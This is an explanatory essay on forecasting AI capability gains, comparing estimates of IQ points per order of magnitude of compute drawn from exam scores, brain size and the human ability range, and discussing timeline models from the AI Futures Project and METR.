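| IQ points per OOM | Basis | Gain from six OOMs | Gain in the value of experiments |
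|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | Successive models' scores on human exams | 108 points | 21 times |
| 50 | The width of the curves for people and models | 300 points | 4,800 times |
| 100 | 30 points for each doubling of lifetime learning | 600 points | 23 million times |

None of the forecasters makes exactly these predictions. Davidson and Houlden use the 30-point rule only to estimate how much room the differences between people imply. They rely on Greenblatt for the effects of six OOMs, and conclude that an AI's lead over a top expert might be about three times the top expert's lead over a median one. Greenblatt's rate also comes with more copies and greater speed, which an IQ score doesn't measure. But the last column shows that if returns are exponential, a fivefold disagreement about points becomes a millionfold disagreement about results.

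Most of the gap between 18 and 100 comes from which evidence is used. The low rate comes from comparing models with other models, using people only as the unit of measurement. The high rate comes from treating people as if they were models of different sizes, and assuming that more computation would raise ability as steeply as it seems to among people.

The link between brain volume and IQ could produce such a steep rate. Greenblatt uses a correlation of 0.3 and a standard deviation (SD) in brain size of 12 per cent. A brain ten times as large as average would be about 20 SDs above the mean (1.12^20 is nearly 10), so the correlation predicts an IQ gain of 6 SDs, or 90 points. A brain twice as large would gain 27 points, almost the same as under the 30-point rule.

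Small changes to this calculation make a large difference to the result. A network ten times as large needs about ten times as much training data to make good use of its size, so training it takes 100 times as much computation. The gain per tenfold increase in computation is then half as large, at 45 points. With the correlation of 0.18 found among siblings and an SD of 10 per cent in brain size, the gain falls to 65 points per tenfold increase in brain size and 33 points per tenfold increase in computation. Both figures also assume that the trend continues up to a brain ten times as large, which is very doubtful given the models of the brain's wiring.

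The low rate has better support because it is based on what has happened when developers increased effective compute. Greenblatt gives the brain comparison some weight because he expects AI to move closer to the brain's steeper curve as it improves, though no one has shown that it will.

### Do people and models differ for the same reasons?

Developers who train the same kind of model at several sizes find that they have to keep multiplying its size or its training data to reduce its errors by equal steps. *Scaling laws vs individual differences* (2022) explains why this is hard to reconcile with the differences between people, whose abilities vary greatly even though their brains are all of similar size.

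A commenter on the LessWrong version of *scaling laws vs individual differences* replied that people differ in much more than scale. They also differ in general health, mutation load, the insulation of their nerve fibres and the mitochondria that supply their cells with energy. All of these affect how well a brain develops its connections, and none of them resembles adding processors to a model.

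At 50 points per OOM, the gap between a person with an IQ of 75 and one with an IQ of 125 is equivalent to a tenfold difference in effective compute between two models. Since nobody's brain does ten times as much raw processing as another healthy person's, most of the difference must have other causes. Perhaps the abler person's brain learns more from the same experience, or uses more of its neurons for abstract thought. The comparison still has some meaning, because effective compute can include better methods. But if abler people mostly have fewer faults, as Grace suggested, a machine can't keep improving in the same way once it has no faults left.

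IQ points add a further difficulty because they are ranks. If an AI with an IQ of 150 gained 300 points, its score of 450 would mean only that someone had extended the scale in equal steps. A scale based on the odds of solving problems can go higher, but IQ scores are known to match such a scale only between about 70 and 145. Above 145, a forecaster has to guess how many IQ points correspond to a given improvement in the odds.

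### Do returns rise or fall at the top?

*Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable*, a forum essay, argues from Albert Einstein's example that capability gains become larger near the top of the human range. In 1905, while working full-time at the Swiss patent office, Einstein proposed that light comes in quanta, explained Brownian motion and introduced special relativity. His brain had not used three times as much computation to learn as an ordinary physics professor's. The essay concludes that a small change in a mind can produce a very large change in what it achieves, and that an AI might make a similar jump without first improving itself.

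Commenters on the essay offered other explanations. One pointed out that only the first person to make a discovery gets the credit, so a slight lead can look enormous. Another suggested that there was little evolutionary pressure for most people to be good at abstract physics, so a small change could make an unusual brain much better at it. Developers already train AI directly for abstract reasoning, which leaves less to gain from such changes. A third noted that billions more people have lived since Einstein without a similar run of breakthroughs, perhaps because the easier discoveries were gone.

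Einstein's career is good evidence that a physicist of his time could do far better than most colleagues, but it can't show how a more intelligent mind would perform. Greenblatt treats the same kind of evidence more carefully. The best AI researchers achieve much more than the median researcher, so he sees no sign that returns to intelligence diminish within the human range, and he expects them not to vanish immediately above it. But six more standard deviations would be a wider range than the one he is extrapolating from, and he accepts that the trend could break early.

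Whether returns seem to rise or fall also depends on the measure. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* defines a language model's accuracy as one divided by its test loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. In the scaling results it discusses, accuracy is proportional to computation raised to the power of 1/20. A millionfold increase in computation (six OOMs) therefore only about doubles accuracy, since 10^(6/20) is about 2. Someone could describe the same increase as doubling accuracy or as adding 108, 300 or 600 IQ points. To find out what that increase achieves in practice, researchers would have to test models on tasks that people care about.

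Greenblatt proposes forecasting from how quickly AI crosses the upper part of the human range, rather than from exams or brains. Suppose AI takes two years to go from the level of a median employee at an AI company to that of its few best researchers, a gap of perhaps three SDs. If the next year brings five years' worth of progress at that pace, AI should advance by another 2.5 such gaps, or 7.5 SDs. Forecasters must correct the earlier pace if AI was already speeding up research. If progress was three times as fast as normal and the crossing took one year, the gap represents three normal years, and five normal years' worth of progress would bring only 1.7 gaps. This method is a better guide than exam scores from far below the top of the human range because it uses the speed of machines themselves near the top. But forecasters can apply it properly only once AI has crossed most of the human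 range, and returns could still fall just beyond that range.

### Why forecasters extrapolate anyway

The AI Futures Project says that data support only some of its model's settings and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Its forecasters use a model anyway because people who rely on intuition also make assumptions, which are harder for others to see and challenge. They also found no reliable expert consensus to follow. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task but 2116 for full automation of all occupations, although the two events are closely related.

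Writing the assumptions down has already exposed errors. The group's earlier model, from April 2025, did not properly account for software research getting harder. Corrections of this kind made its median date for full automation of coding three to five years later, a larger change than any new evidence had caused. Such models are worth building because they expose these errors, but corrections this large are also a good reason not to rely on their exact numbers.

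Some striking forecasts don't rely on the human range. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from a group that tests AI systems, uses eight settings, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. The METR model leaves out superhuman research taste, so it needs no estimate of how much an extra SD is worth. In most of its simulations, AI becomes between a thousand and ten million times as efficient by 2035, and research output grows by a factor of 300 to 3,000. Growth on that scale could come from cheaper and more plentiful research, even if no machine ever chose experiments better than the best person.
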